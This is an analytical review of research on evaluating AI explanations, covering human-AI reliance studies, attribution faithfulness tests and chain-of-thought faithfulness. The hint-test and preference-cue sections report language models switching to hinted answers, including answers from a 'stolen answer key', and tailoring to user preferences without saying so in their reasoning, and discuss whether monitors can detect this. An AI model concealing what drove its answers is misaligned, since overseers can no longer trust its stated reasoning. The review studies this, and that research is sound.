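In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared a language model's written explanations of its answers with a display of the probability of each possible answer. They tested both on visual puzzles in which people must work out the missing panel of a pattern. They assigned 100 university students to five groups of 20. Each student worked on ten puzzles, and in the four groups with AI help, the AI was right on six of them.

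Because these puzzles have several possible answers, Cohen and colleagues count an error as recovered only if the student rejects the wrong answer and picks the right one.

| Support | Followed right answers | Recovered from errors |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with written explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% |
| Answer with probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% |

These recovery rates correspond to 13 of 80 errors caught with a written explanation and 30 of 80 with probabilities, as each group had 20 students who faced four errors each. The test across all four groups with AI help fell just short of the usual threshold for significance ($p = 0.055$). The August 2026 revision therefore calls the lead of probabilities descriptive and reports that no added form of support significantly beat the AI's answer alone.

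The difference in accuracy was also much smaller than the difference in recovery. Since the AI was right on 60% of the puzzles, the figures in the table give an overall accuracy of 57.0% for written explanations and 60.5% for probabilities. Students with probabilities caught more errors but rejected more right answers, so they were about as accurate as the AI alone.

Even a significant result would have been hard to interpret, because the two groups received answers from different models. One group saw answers and written explanations from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a language model, while the other saw answers and probabilities from DCNet, a network trained on such puzzles. The students who saw probabilities may have caught more errors because DCNet's errors were easier to catch. Giving both groups the same answers would have removed this problem.

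An earlier study showed each of 27 students the AI's answer and then the explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after the answer, then stayed level at 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence, on a five-point scale, barely changed after the answer, from 3.66 to 3.61, but rose to 3.81 after the explanation even though their decisions were no more accurate.

The result was very different when 80 students in four groups worked on logic questions from the law school test. All the AI's answers came from ChatGPT-5.

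| Support | Followed right answers | Recovered from errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer with probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Answer with an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer with the AI's written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Only students who saw the AI's explanations beat the AI's accuracy of 60%. The explanations raised students' accuracy by 24 points compared with showing the answer alone. About 16 of those points came from accepting more right answers and 8 from catching more errors, so most of the gain came from reducing underreliance. Students who saw the explanations still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

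The gain in accuracy is large, but the evidence on recovery is less reliable. Cohen and colleagues report the same test statistic and effect size for recovery as for accuracy. Two different outcomes are very unlikely to give identical results, so one set of figures is probably a copying error. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the best kind of support depends on the task. That may be right, but the two experiments also differed in the AI model, the quality of the explanations and how informative the probabilities were. On the logic questions, the AI was often very confident in its wrong answers, which would make probabilities much less useful.

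### Experiments with doctors

*Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites interviews in which clinical professionals said explanations were essential to keeping their trust, especially when the AI disagreed with them. It also cites a meta-analysis of 52 health-care studies, in which AI generally improved clinicians' performance, but clinicians working with AI outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected. The interviews cover what clinicians want and the meta-analysis covers AI help as a whole, so neither shows that explanations improve diagnoses.

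Recent clinical experiments often have the same gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a randomised study in which physicians interviewed simulated patients by voice, with or without an AI that suggested diagnoses. The researchers expected the AI to raise accuracy, but also to lead physicians to submit some of its wrong diagnoses. Measuring both is good practice, but the study compares AI help with no diagnostic aids, so it can't isolate the effect of an explanation. It also can't show whether the AI is better than the reference works a doctor would normally consult.

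In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, doctors checked 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung. After giving an opinion on each X-ray, they saw the AI's annotation of it and said whether they would order a CT scan. Showing each case twice can reveal how a doctor's plan changed. But the doctors also had to name the cause of the change, with answer options such as "the AI made me drop the CT", and people are often wrong about what changed their minds. A comparison group that took a second look without the annotation would have allowed a better measure of its effect. Another group that saw only the AI's verdict would have shown whether marking the image added anything.

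A clinical trial of explanations needs to randomly assign doctors to see either the AI's answer alone or the same answer with an explanation, and to include enough cases in which the AI is wrong. It should also record how long doctors take, because an explanation that let them check an answer just as accurately in half the time would be valuable. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study of screening cancer patients for clinical trials, in which teams of people and AI matched the accuracy of manual review but took much less time.

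### Why the results differ

One account is that explanations persuade people whether or not the advice is right. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, describe a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation for wrong advice leads people to trust it. If this account is right, explanations should increase acceptance of both right and wrong answers, as they did for the beer reviews and logic questions in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues. iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* reports a similar result for people screening real entries to a competition for social projects. The AI's recommendations improved their decisions, but adding a written explanation made them follow the AI more without improving their decisions further. The news report gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect was.

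Persuasion can't fully explain overreliance, because written directions through a maze didn't increase it compared with no explanation. A direct test would keep the information the same and vary how persuasively the explanation presents it. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) points out that researchers have usually measured persuasiveness as an outcome instead of varying it.

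Another account is that people don't engage with explanations. This would explain why the written directions made no difference and higher pay reduced overreliance. Designers can also force people to think, for example by making them wait before they see the explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite a study in which such measures reduced overreliance but also led people to accept less of the right advice, which suggests that it is easier to make people more suspicious than to make them better at telling good advice from bad.

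The third account is that explanations help only when they make the answer easier to check. The hard mazes are the best evidence for it, and it may also explain the results of Cohen and colleagues. A logic question and a written argument about it are both text, but a reader has to translate a description of shapes back into a picture, as with written directions through a maze. In the fact-checking experiment in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 208 online workers saw different combinations of AI explanations and underlying evidence. Workers who said they relied more on the AI tended to use its explanations, while the others tended to use the evidence. This is only a correlation, and cautious people may simply prefer evidence.

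However, people don't always benefit from an explanation they could check. Participants in the experiment by Bansal and colleagues could also have checked the arguments about logic questions, but the arguments didn't help them. According to the cost-benefit theory, this was because checking took as much effort as solving the problem. The theory combines all three accounts, because people who find checking too much effort may either ignore the explanation or be persuaded by it. But it could be made to fit any result after the fact unless researchers measure the effort of checking in advance, for instance by timing people as they solve the task alone and as they verify an explanation.

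When an explanation lists a missed payment as the main reason a model rejected a loan application, the loan officer can check whether that entry is correct. An error would be a good reason to override the model. If the entry is correct, the officer still has to judge whether one missed payment should count for so much, and the explanation doesn't help with that.

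## Testing explanations of and by language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. An attribution can explain the output by scoring the tokens in the prompt, and researchers can test those scores by removing tokens. The model can also write its own explanation, often as visible reasoning before the answer. A written explanation has no scores to rank, so researchers compare it with how the model behaves on other inputs.

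### Attributions when the output is a text

A classifier produces one output per input, but a language model writes its reply one token at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks a token and adds it to the text. A word in the prompt may matter a lot for the third word of the reply and hardly at all for the twentieth, so the researcher has to decide which steps to test.

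Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, tested the step at which the model writes its label, such as "Positive", when the task was classification. For longer replies they ran the test at every fifth generated token and averaged the results. They compare the token probabilities before and after removal, $p$ and $p'$, with the Hellinger distance:

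$$H(p, p') = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{\sum_i \left(\sqrt{p_i} - \sqrt{p'_i}\right)^2}$$

The distance is 0 if the probabilities don't change and 1 if the two sets of probabilities have no token in common. If "Positive" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and "Negative" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the distance is 0.32. It also counts changes in the probabilities of tokens that the model didn't choose, so a prompt word can look important without affecting the token the user asked about.

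Evaluators must also decide what to put in place of a removed token. Huang and Chan replace its embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model, with zeros. They choose which tokens to remove by a method that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024, which keeps each token with a probability equal to its attribution score, scaled from 0 to 1. This random choice is meant to make the altered prompts more like ordinary text. But in Huang and Chan's version, every altered prompt still mixes intact tokens with zeroed ones. If a model never trained on masked text, each of these prompts is unlike its training data, and averaging over many of them doesn't change that.

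The method gives soft versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Soft sufficiency keeps mostly high-scoring tokens, while soft comprehensiveness removes them. Both scores are relative to the effect of zeroing the whole prompt. Higher is better for both, because soft sufficiency measures how much of the original output is preserved rather than how much is lost.

Suppose an attribution gives four words the scores 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. The sufficiency test keeps 1.6 words on average. Halving every score leaves the ranking and proportions unchanged, but the test now keeps only 0.8 words, so the output will probably change more and the attribution will look worse. The effect was large on film reviews, where random scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency of 0.132, while integrated gradients kept 18 and had 0.089. Random scores beat every established method in that comparison.

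Huang and Chan correct this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen so that the average score equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i^{\alpha} = \pi$$

Here $m$ is the number of tokens and $s_i$ is the score of token $i$. Every method then keeps the same expected number of tokens. They repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the curve. In the example, a power of about 0.54 turns the halved scores into 0.61, 0.42, 0.29 and 0.29, which again keep 1.6 words on average. The correction removes the largest distortion, but these scores are closer together than the original ones, so rescaling a method's scores can still change its result.

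### Which methods did best

Huang and Chan ran the corrected test on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, using three classification datasets and two that require longer replies, then repeated it on Llama-3.1-70B. They included their own new method, Grad-ELLM, which combines gradients with information from the model's attention layers. Value Zeroing, a competing method, zeroes one token's representation at a time and records the effect. The table shows the averages for the 70B model.

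| Method | Soft comprehensiveness | Soft sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 |
| Attention weights | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Plain gradient | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.378 | 0.593 |
| Random scores | 0.377 | 0.510 |
| Gradient times input | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.370 | 0.590 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 |

Every method did better than random scores on sufficiency, but three well-known methods did worse than random scores on comprehensiveness. On both smaller models, Grad-ELLM again ranked first on comprehensiveness but only seventh of nine on sufficiency.

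Grad-ELLM's lead is uncertain for two reasons. On one of the smaller models, the lead depends on a single dataset of yes-or-no questions. Removing some of the words in those questions changed the output more than removing all of them, which pushed the scores to around 2. Averaged over the other four datasets, Value Zeroing and attention weights both score 0.57, and Grad-ELLM scores 0.55. Huang and Chan also chose how many layers Grad-ELLM uses by trying several settings on the same metrics used to compare the methods, while most of the other methods ran with default settings.

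Removing a token makes the attention layers draw more heavily on the tokens that remain. Huang and Chan repeated the test with the attention weights frozen at their values for the intact prompt. This measures what a token contributed in its original context, without the model's adjustment to its removal. On one of the smaller models, freezing the weights moved Grad-ELLM from first to seventh on comprehensiveness.

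### Adding a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

The usual test of a model's own reasoning plants an influence that the researcher knows about:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor believes it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

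Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the approach to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as suggested answers changed models' answers without appearing in the models' explanations. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the approach to reasoning models, which developers train to write long reasoning before they answer. When hints changed the models' answers, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39%.

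Young tested 12 models with public weights on 498 questions, using the same six types of hint. The text-based hints changed 10,276 answers. One judge, Claude Sonnet 4, classified the models as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these cases. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second procedure searched the reasoning for keywords such as "professor" and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models. It gave an overall rate of 82.6%.

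| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords, then panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A stolen answer key lists this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The keyword search counted any mention of the professor, whereas Sonnet had to judge whether the reasoning depended on the professor's opinion. The ranking of the models also changed, with Qwen3.5-27B first by keywords and seventh by Sonnet's judgements. For DeepSeek-R1, Young's rate of 74.8% is almost twice the earlier 39%, perhaps because his hints were more explicit. An acknowledgement rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the hints were worded and what instructions the judge received.

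Some answers may also have changed by chance. Adding any sentence to a prompt can change the answer of a model that is unsure between two options. Young's sixth hint only reordered the options, and it changed 186 of about 6,000 answers to the target. If chance alone changed that many, it would account for more than a quarter of the 650 answers that changed after the model was told it had given the answer before. The hint's content would not have influenced those answers, so the reasoning would have omitted nothing by not mentioning it. Adding an irrelevant sentence instead of a hint would show how common such changes are.

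Users often see only the final answer, which usually doesn't acknowledge the hint. By a keyword count, models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time, but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. Young suggests that models systematically suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that final answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning.

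### Preferences found in emails and notes

The newest study also places cues outside the question. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) asked 15 open-weight models about disputed matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling refugees. Each test prompt contained a cue to the user's own preference, either in the user's message or in the result of a software tool. The cue was either a summary of the preference or raw material, such as emails, from which the model had to infer it.

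To pass this test, the reasoning must state that the model is tailoring its answer to the preference, not just mention the preference. If 50% of answers match the preference and 40% of those come with such a statement, then 30% of all answers match it without one. This last figure is worth reporting because a model that rarely follows preferences has little to disclose, even if its disclosure rate is low.

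All 15 models made such statements less often when the preference came from a tool than when it was in the user's message, and less often when they had to infer it. The share of answers that matched the preference without such a statement was 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the preference came from a tool.

Some of these matches may be coincidences. The study gives each scenario once with a preference for one side and once for the other, so a model that always took the same side would match half the time. The matching rates were between 43% and 58%. Gema and colleagues count only cases in which the model took no firm side without the cue, which reduces coincidental matches but can't eliminate them, because a model's answers vary between runs. If tool results influence models less, more of the matches there would be coincidental, which would widen the gap in silent matches. Comparing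 how often a model takes a given side when the cue favours it and when the cue opposes it would show how much of the gap these coincidences explain.

Gema and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning helps an overseer detect tailored answers. They had another language model, GPT-5.6-Luna, rate how far each answer had been tailored. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means that the model always rated tailored answers above others. With both the answer and the reasoning, it scored 0.71 to 0.73. Most of what it could detect was already in the answer, as the reasoning accounted for only 0.01 to 0.02 of the score when the preference was in the user's message and for no detectable amount when the preference came from a tool.

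### What silence about a hint shows

If a hint changed a model's answer but the model's reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the explanation is incomplete. People therefore can't rely on such explanations to rule out hidden influences. For example, a bank couldn't conclude that its model ignores race just because the model's reasoning never mentions it.

But when a language model doesn't mention a hint it used, the reasons it states may be true but incomplete. For example, it might use those reasons to narrow four options to two and then use the hint to choose between them.

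*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) looks for such incompleteness by sampling many explanations of the same answer and measuring how the chance of finding at least one faithful explanation grows with the number of samples. With a hint from a professor, that chance reached nearly 0.9 at 16 samples for one small model. With hints in metadata or in a pattern of black squares, extra samples made little difference. The professor result suggests that the model sometimes leaves out a hint it could have reported. A single explanation may still be likely to omit the hint, because a model that mentioned it only 13% of the time would have about a 0.9 chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent samples.

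Hint tests may also examine reasoning where it is least faithful, since a model can copy a suggested answer without working anything out. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites two studies in which reasoning tended to be faithful when the model needed it to perform the task, and a third in which models kept writing long after settling on an answer. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) cites an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which simple classifiers, using a model's internal activations from before it had written anything, predicted its use of hints as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning did. The hint's influence may therefore be present before the reasoning starts, although the classifiers could instead have been detecting that the model was unsure about the question.

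Researchers can alter a model's written reasoning to test whether its answer depends on it. According to Young, Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models or inserted mistakes, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly between tasks. If corrupting a step doesn't change the answer, the model probably didn't need that step, even if the original reasoning disclosed every hint.

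### Predicting related answers from an explanation

In 2023, Chen and colleagues proposed another test, counterfactual simulatability, which doesn't require a planted influence. A reader, who can be a second language model, infers from the explanation how the original model would answer related questions. The researcher then puts those questions to the original model and checks whether its answers match.

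In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026) describe two parts of the test. Precision is whether the implied predictions are correct, and generality is how much of the model's behaviour they cover. Suppose a model rejects a loan application and explains that the applicant's income is below 30,000. This implies it would also reject a similar applicant who earns 25,000. If it approves that applicant, the explanation is imprecise. An explanation that applied only to people with exactly the same income, age and address could be precise but would have almost no generality.

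Their benchmark of 41 scenarios scores explanations this way, but the models being explained are three programs that play a survival game. The programs' developers rewarded one for finding diamonds and another for collecting items, and penalised the third for attacking monsters. In each scenario, a language model answers a question about one of the programs, such as why it is making a pickaxe instead of a sword. An evaluating language model then uses the explanation to propose five changes to the game and predict the program's action after each. The benchmark runs the program on the changed games, so the reference answers are the program's actual actions, not another model's opinion.

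A language model without explanation tools got 14% of these predictions right. With tools such as SHAP and a structured procedure for using them, it got 17%, although the evaluator rated the fluency of those explanations at 0.99 out of 1. The researchers' own system, FAX, got 46%. It splits a draft explanation into separate claims, tests doubtful ones by changing the game and running the program, and then rewrites the draft. Asking the language model to reflect on its draft without testing it gave 18%, so rewriting alone doesn't explain the gain.

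However, FAX and the benchmark both work by changing the game and running the program. An explanation from FAX can report what happened after a particular change, and the evaluator may then propose that change or a similar one. This could inflate FAX's score, just as showing people the answer to a test question would inflate their score in a forward simulation. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explanations about a few simple, directly tested behaviours may lead to easier questions, and suggest adding a fixed set of changes that doesn't depend on the explanation. They didn't test whether the explanations help people.

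A language model can also score well by using general knowledge. Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison on models that predict diabetes, credit risk and reoffending, where guessing would score 0.50. A language model without tools scored 0.74, ahead of FAX at 0.70, presumably by using general knowledge such as the link between high glucose and diabetes. When they removed the most important feature from each predictive model and retrained the model, the score without tools fell to 0.60 according to their table, or 0.68 according to their text, while FAX scored 0.71. As in simulation tests with people, a control without the explanation would show how much the explanation adds to the score.

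### Six ways to show a model's reasoning

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested how well people could check written reasoning from GPT-5 in six formats. The problems covered arithmetic, logic and factual questions. The researchers kept only the problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in every format, then inserted a single error into some of the reasoning. Fifty participants, recruited through announcements in university classes, had to find the error or say that there was none.

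| Format | Preferred overall | False alarms | Found the error | Easy to understand (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3.66 |
| Plain step-by-step reasoning | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 4.12 |
| Majority answer from five attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 3.61 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 3.62 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 3.28 |
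| General template, then solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 3.08 |

Lim and colleagues conclude that people prefer formats with explicit plans or subproblems but are better at checking simpler reasoning. The evidence for the preference is weak, since 13 people (26%) preferred plans and 11 (22%) preferred plain reasoning. Across eight more specific questions, such as which format made the steps easiest to understand, participants chose plain reasoning most often, with 91 selections against 87 for plans.

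The false-alarm rates are also uncertain. Each participant judged each format only once, so the lowest and highest rates could represent as few as 2 false alarms in 26 answers and 5 in 24. That difference could easily be chance, and the main text reports no significance tests. The gap in finding errors between plain reasoning and plans is probably too large to be chance. But participants found errors almost as often when the reasoning was split into smaller questions as they did with plain reasoning, so structure itself doesn't seem to be the problem. The formats also differed in wording and length, and only two of them had errors inserted in the factual questions.

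The inserted errors did not affect how GPT-5 reached its answers. Finding one shows that a person can check the argument on the screen, which is useful for catching mistakes, but not that the person has learned how the model works.

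## Do automatic scores predict usefulness

Software can run a removal test on thousands of explanations without recruiting anyone. If the methods that score well on such tests also helped people most, researchers could choose between methods by their scores and keep experiments with people for a final check. To find out whether they do, a study has to measure both the scores and how well people do with the explanations. Few studies have done this, and the main ones used image classifiers.

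### Heatmaps and similar photographs

Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 online workers to judge whether a network had labelled photographs correctly. Half the workers saw ImageNet photographs, and the other half saw photographs of dogs from 120 breeds. Each worker judged 30 photographs, some correctly labelled, some mislabelled, and some altered very slightly to make the network fail.

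All five groups saw the network's label and its confidence, and one group saw nothing else. Two groups also saw a heatmap, one from Grad-CAM and the other from extremal perturbation (EP), which searches for the parts of the image that most support the label. A third group saw a heatmap from a salient-object detector, a separate program that marks whatever stands out in the image without using the classifier. A fourth saw three training photographs with the predicted label, chosen because the network represented them most similarly to the image being judged. The table shows how often each group correctly judged whether the label was right.

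| Shown besides label and confidence | ImageNet | Dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| EP | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Salient-object map | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, so the two that explained the classifier had no clear advantage over the one that ignored it. On dogs, people did significantly worse with EP or similar photographs than with no explanation. But the most useful explanation depended on the mix of test images. When Nguyen and colleagues left out the altered images and weighted the rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, similar photographs gave the best result on dogs (82.9%).

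For Grad-CAM and EP, they also compared people's accuracy on each photograph with three automatic scores of how well the heatmap matches a box that a person drew around the object. The correlations were 0.22, 0.15 and 0.21 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and between −0.12 and 0.07 in every other case.

These correlations provide little evidence about faithfulness, because agreement with a hand-drawn box measures plausibility. *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* (2021) and *AttributionLab* (2023) both warn against judging attributions by what people expect to see.

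The correlations are also probably too low. Only about two people judged each photograph with each kind of heatmap, so the measured accuracy for a single photograph is mostly noise. For example, if people were right 80% of the time on average, and the true rate varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 20 points, even a score that predicted the true rate perfectly would have a correlation of only about 0.63 with the average of two answers. The correlations cover only photographs that the network labelled correctly, so they don't show whether a well-placed heatmap helps people catch mistakes. The study also compared only two methods, so it can't show whether these scores identify the better method.

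A smaller test with 11 machine learning researchers also favoured similar photographs over Grad-CAM, by 76.7% to 68.0%. The reported spread implies a 95% confidence interval of about −2 to 19 points for the difference, so it could be due to chance.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, did compare faithfulness scores with a measure of usefulness. They ran a forward simulation test in three settings:

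- A classifier separated huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass.
- A classifier separated two families of leaves that most people can't tell apart.
- A classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes.

They recruited 1,150 online workers, of whom 723 passed the screening, or about 30 per condition in each setting. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the model's outputs and, in most groups, heatmaps, then predicted the outputs for seven new images without heatmaps. They could look back at that round's five examples, so the test depended less on memory than Hase and Bansal's. A control group saw heatmaps of whatever stood out in the image, made without the model.

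The table shows each group's accuracy divided by that of people who saw no heatmaps, averaged over the three rounds. Bold marks a significant improvement.

| Heatmap | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1.06 | **1.13** | 1.00 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | **1.11** | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | **1.20** | **1.13** | 0.93 |
| Grad-CAM | **1.34** | 1.10 | 0.90 |
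| Occlusion | **1.22** | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

With Grad-CAM, people correctly predicted the husky classifier's output 82% of the time on average, compared with 62% without a heatmap, but no method helped with the foxes.

Colin and colleagues then plotted these results against deletion test scores. They found a weak relationship, possibly a negative one, and some of the least useful methods had some of the best deletion scores. The insertion test and faithfulness correlation predicted usefulness no better. They conclude that faithfulness scores predict usefulness poorly, but they give no correlation coefficients.

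The study suggests that a strong positive relationship is unlikely, but it can't rule out a moderate one. With six methods, a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to be significant at the 5% level, and an observed correlation of zero would have a 95% confidence interval from −0.81 to 0.81. Combining the settings gives 18 points, but the same six methods appear in each setting, and the six points for foxes come from a task where nothing helped. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability would take about 29 methods, and they would have to differ more than these do, since SmoothGrad is an average of plain gradients.

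Two earlier papers, *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models* (2019) and *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning* (2021), ran similar experiments and also reported that automatic metrics didn't represent what made explanations useful to people. Their methods and conclusions are so alike that they may not be independent confirmations.

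The ranking of the methods by usefulness also changed between tasks. From the table, the rank correlation between the husky and leaf results is about −0.1. Colin and colleagues suggest that the level of detail matters, since Grad-CAM's coarse maps suit a large patch of snow, while the plain gradient can pick out the veins of a leaf. If so, no single ranking of methods can match their usefulness on both tasks, even if it reflects faithfulness accurately.

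Colin and colleagues also looked for a better predictor of usefulness. A heatmap shows which parts of an image influenced the model's output, but not which features in those parts mattered. If it highlights the ears of both kinds of fox, and the ears look alike, the viewer learns little. They therefore measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, using an automatic score designed to match human judgements of similarity. Heatmaps tended to be less useful when the regions looked more similar, and the published figures give a correlation of about −0.75 over all 18 combinations.

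The idea is promising but needs a new test, because the researchers tried this measure after faithfulness and visual complexity had failed to explain the results, and because much of the correlation comes from differences between only three settings. They also suggest that heatmaps may stop helping once the regions are similar enough. Their results count against a fixed threshold, since integrated gradients had a similarity score of 0.411 on the leaves, slightly above every score on the foxes, and still helped people significantly.

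### Predictions and preferences as proxies

Forward simulation is closer to real use than a deletion curve, but it is still a proxy for the decisions people make with a model. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether its results carry over to those decisions. They showed people 24 photographs of meals, each with the question of whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered correctly 75% of the time.

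The AI gave two kinds of explanation. Example explanations showed four meals that it treated as similar, and ingredient explanations listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In the first experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer from the explanation. In the second, 102 people answered the question about fat themselves, and 65 of them also saw the AI's answer and explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds.

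| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's answer correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Preferred when predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred when making the decision | 37% | 63% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference between the explanations, but people making decisions caught more of the AI's mistakes with examples than with ingredient lists ($p = 0.01$). They still preferred the lists and trusted them more. A designer who relied on their preferences would have chosen the lists, with which people missed more mistakes.

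Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the explanations in either task, and the contrast appeared only when the AI was wrong. The preference from the prediction task also favoured the explanation that helped people catch more errors, but with two options that would happen half the time by chance. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, so the pattern is probably real for these explanations, though it may not hold for others.

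They argue that predicting the AI's output forces people to study its explanations, while people making a decision can ignore them. A third study fits this account. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them pay more attention to the explanations.

Even the second experiment was only a partial substitute for real use, because participants didn't have to eat the meals. In the prediction task, people could see the explanation, unlike in the tests by Hase and Bansal and by Colin and colleagues. This study can't show whether a test on new cases without explanations would predict decisions better or worse.

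### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Participants in the husky test could see the snow and had been asked to work out the model's rule, but an engineer checking a new model often doesn't know whether it uses a shortcut or what the shortcut would look like. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted artefacts in training images, confirmed that the resulting models relied on them, and then tested three kinds of explanation: attributions, concept-based explanations, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an output.

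All three were ineffective when the user didn't know about the artefact in advance, especially when it was hard to see, such as a blurred background. If a model relies on blur, a heatmap may highlight the background, but it can't show that the blur is what matters. A user who already suspects blur can sharpen the picture and run the model again, but other users may conclude that the model uses the scenery.

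Attributions also suggested shortcuts in models that didn't use one. These false alarms matter most when shortcuts are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 models use a shortcut, and attributions flag 8 of them along with 27 of the 90 sound models. Only 8 of the 35 warnings would be correct, so an engineer might soon ignore them.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts. It compares explanations of models that rely on a planted shortcut with explanations of models that don't. A consistent difference would show that the explanations contain a trace of the shortcut. But an engineer usually has only one model and no copy without the shortcut to compare it with, so a person may miss a trace that an algorithm can find.

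### Software in place of people

If automatic scores can't predict usefulness, researchers can simulate the people instead. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022) train a machine learning model, which they call an agent, on the information that study participants would see. The agent then does the participants' task, such as predicting a model's output or finding a fault in a model. Its accuracy on new cases estimates how much the explanation could help with that task. They report that this method identified the explanations that helped people in three kinds of task, and recommend using it to choose what to test in a full study.

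Simulation is the only one of the three substitutes described here that aims to predict people's *performance*. It measures whether an explanation contains the necessary information, but people may not use it. For example, an agent could soon learn to add up Shapley values to get a model's output, but many people would never think of doing so. People also know things that an agent doesn't, such as that wolves often appear in photographs with snow, so an explanation that fails the simulation could still help them. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (2023) calls the original check against people cursory and questions whether the approach generalises to real uses such as fraud detection. Rong and colleagues also suggest simulation as a cheaper way to evaluate explanations, but warn that automatic measures are not guaranteed to reflect what people prefer.

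Language models can predict people's *ratings*. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5.4 to rate explanations from 1 to 7 on eight qualities, including clarity, faithfulness and actionability (how much an explanation helps someone take the right next step). GPT-5.4 answers as a developer, a data scientist, a manager or an end user, depending on the prompt. To check its ratings, 48 people rated explanations of a single prediction about whether a telephone customer would leave. The rank correlation between the average ratings from people and from GPT-5.4 was 0.693.

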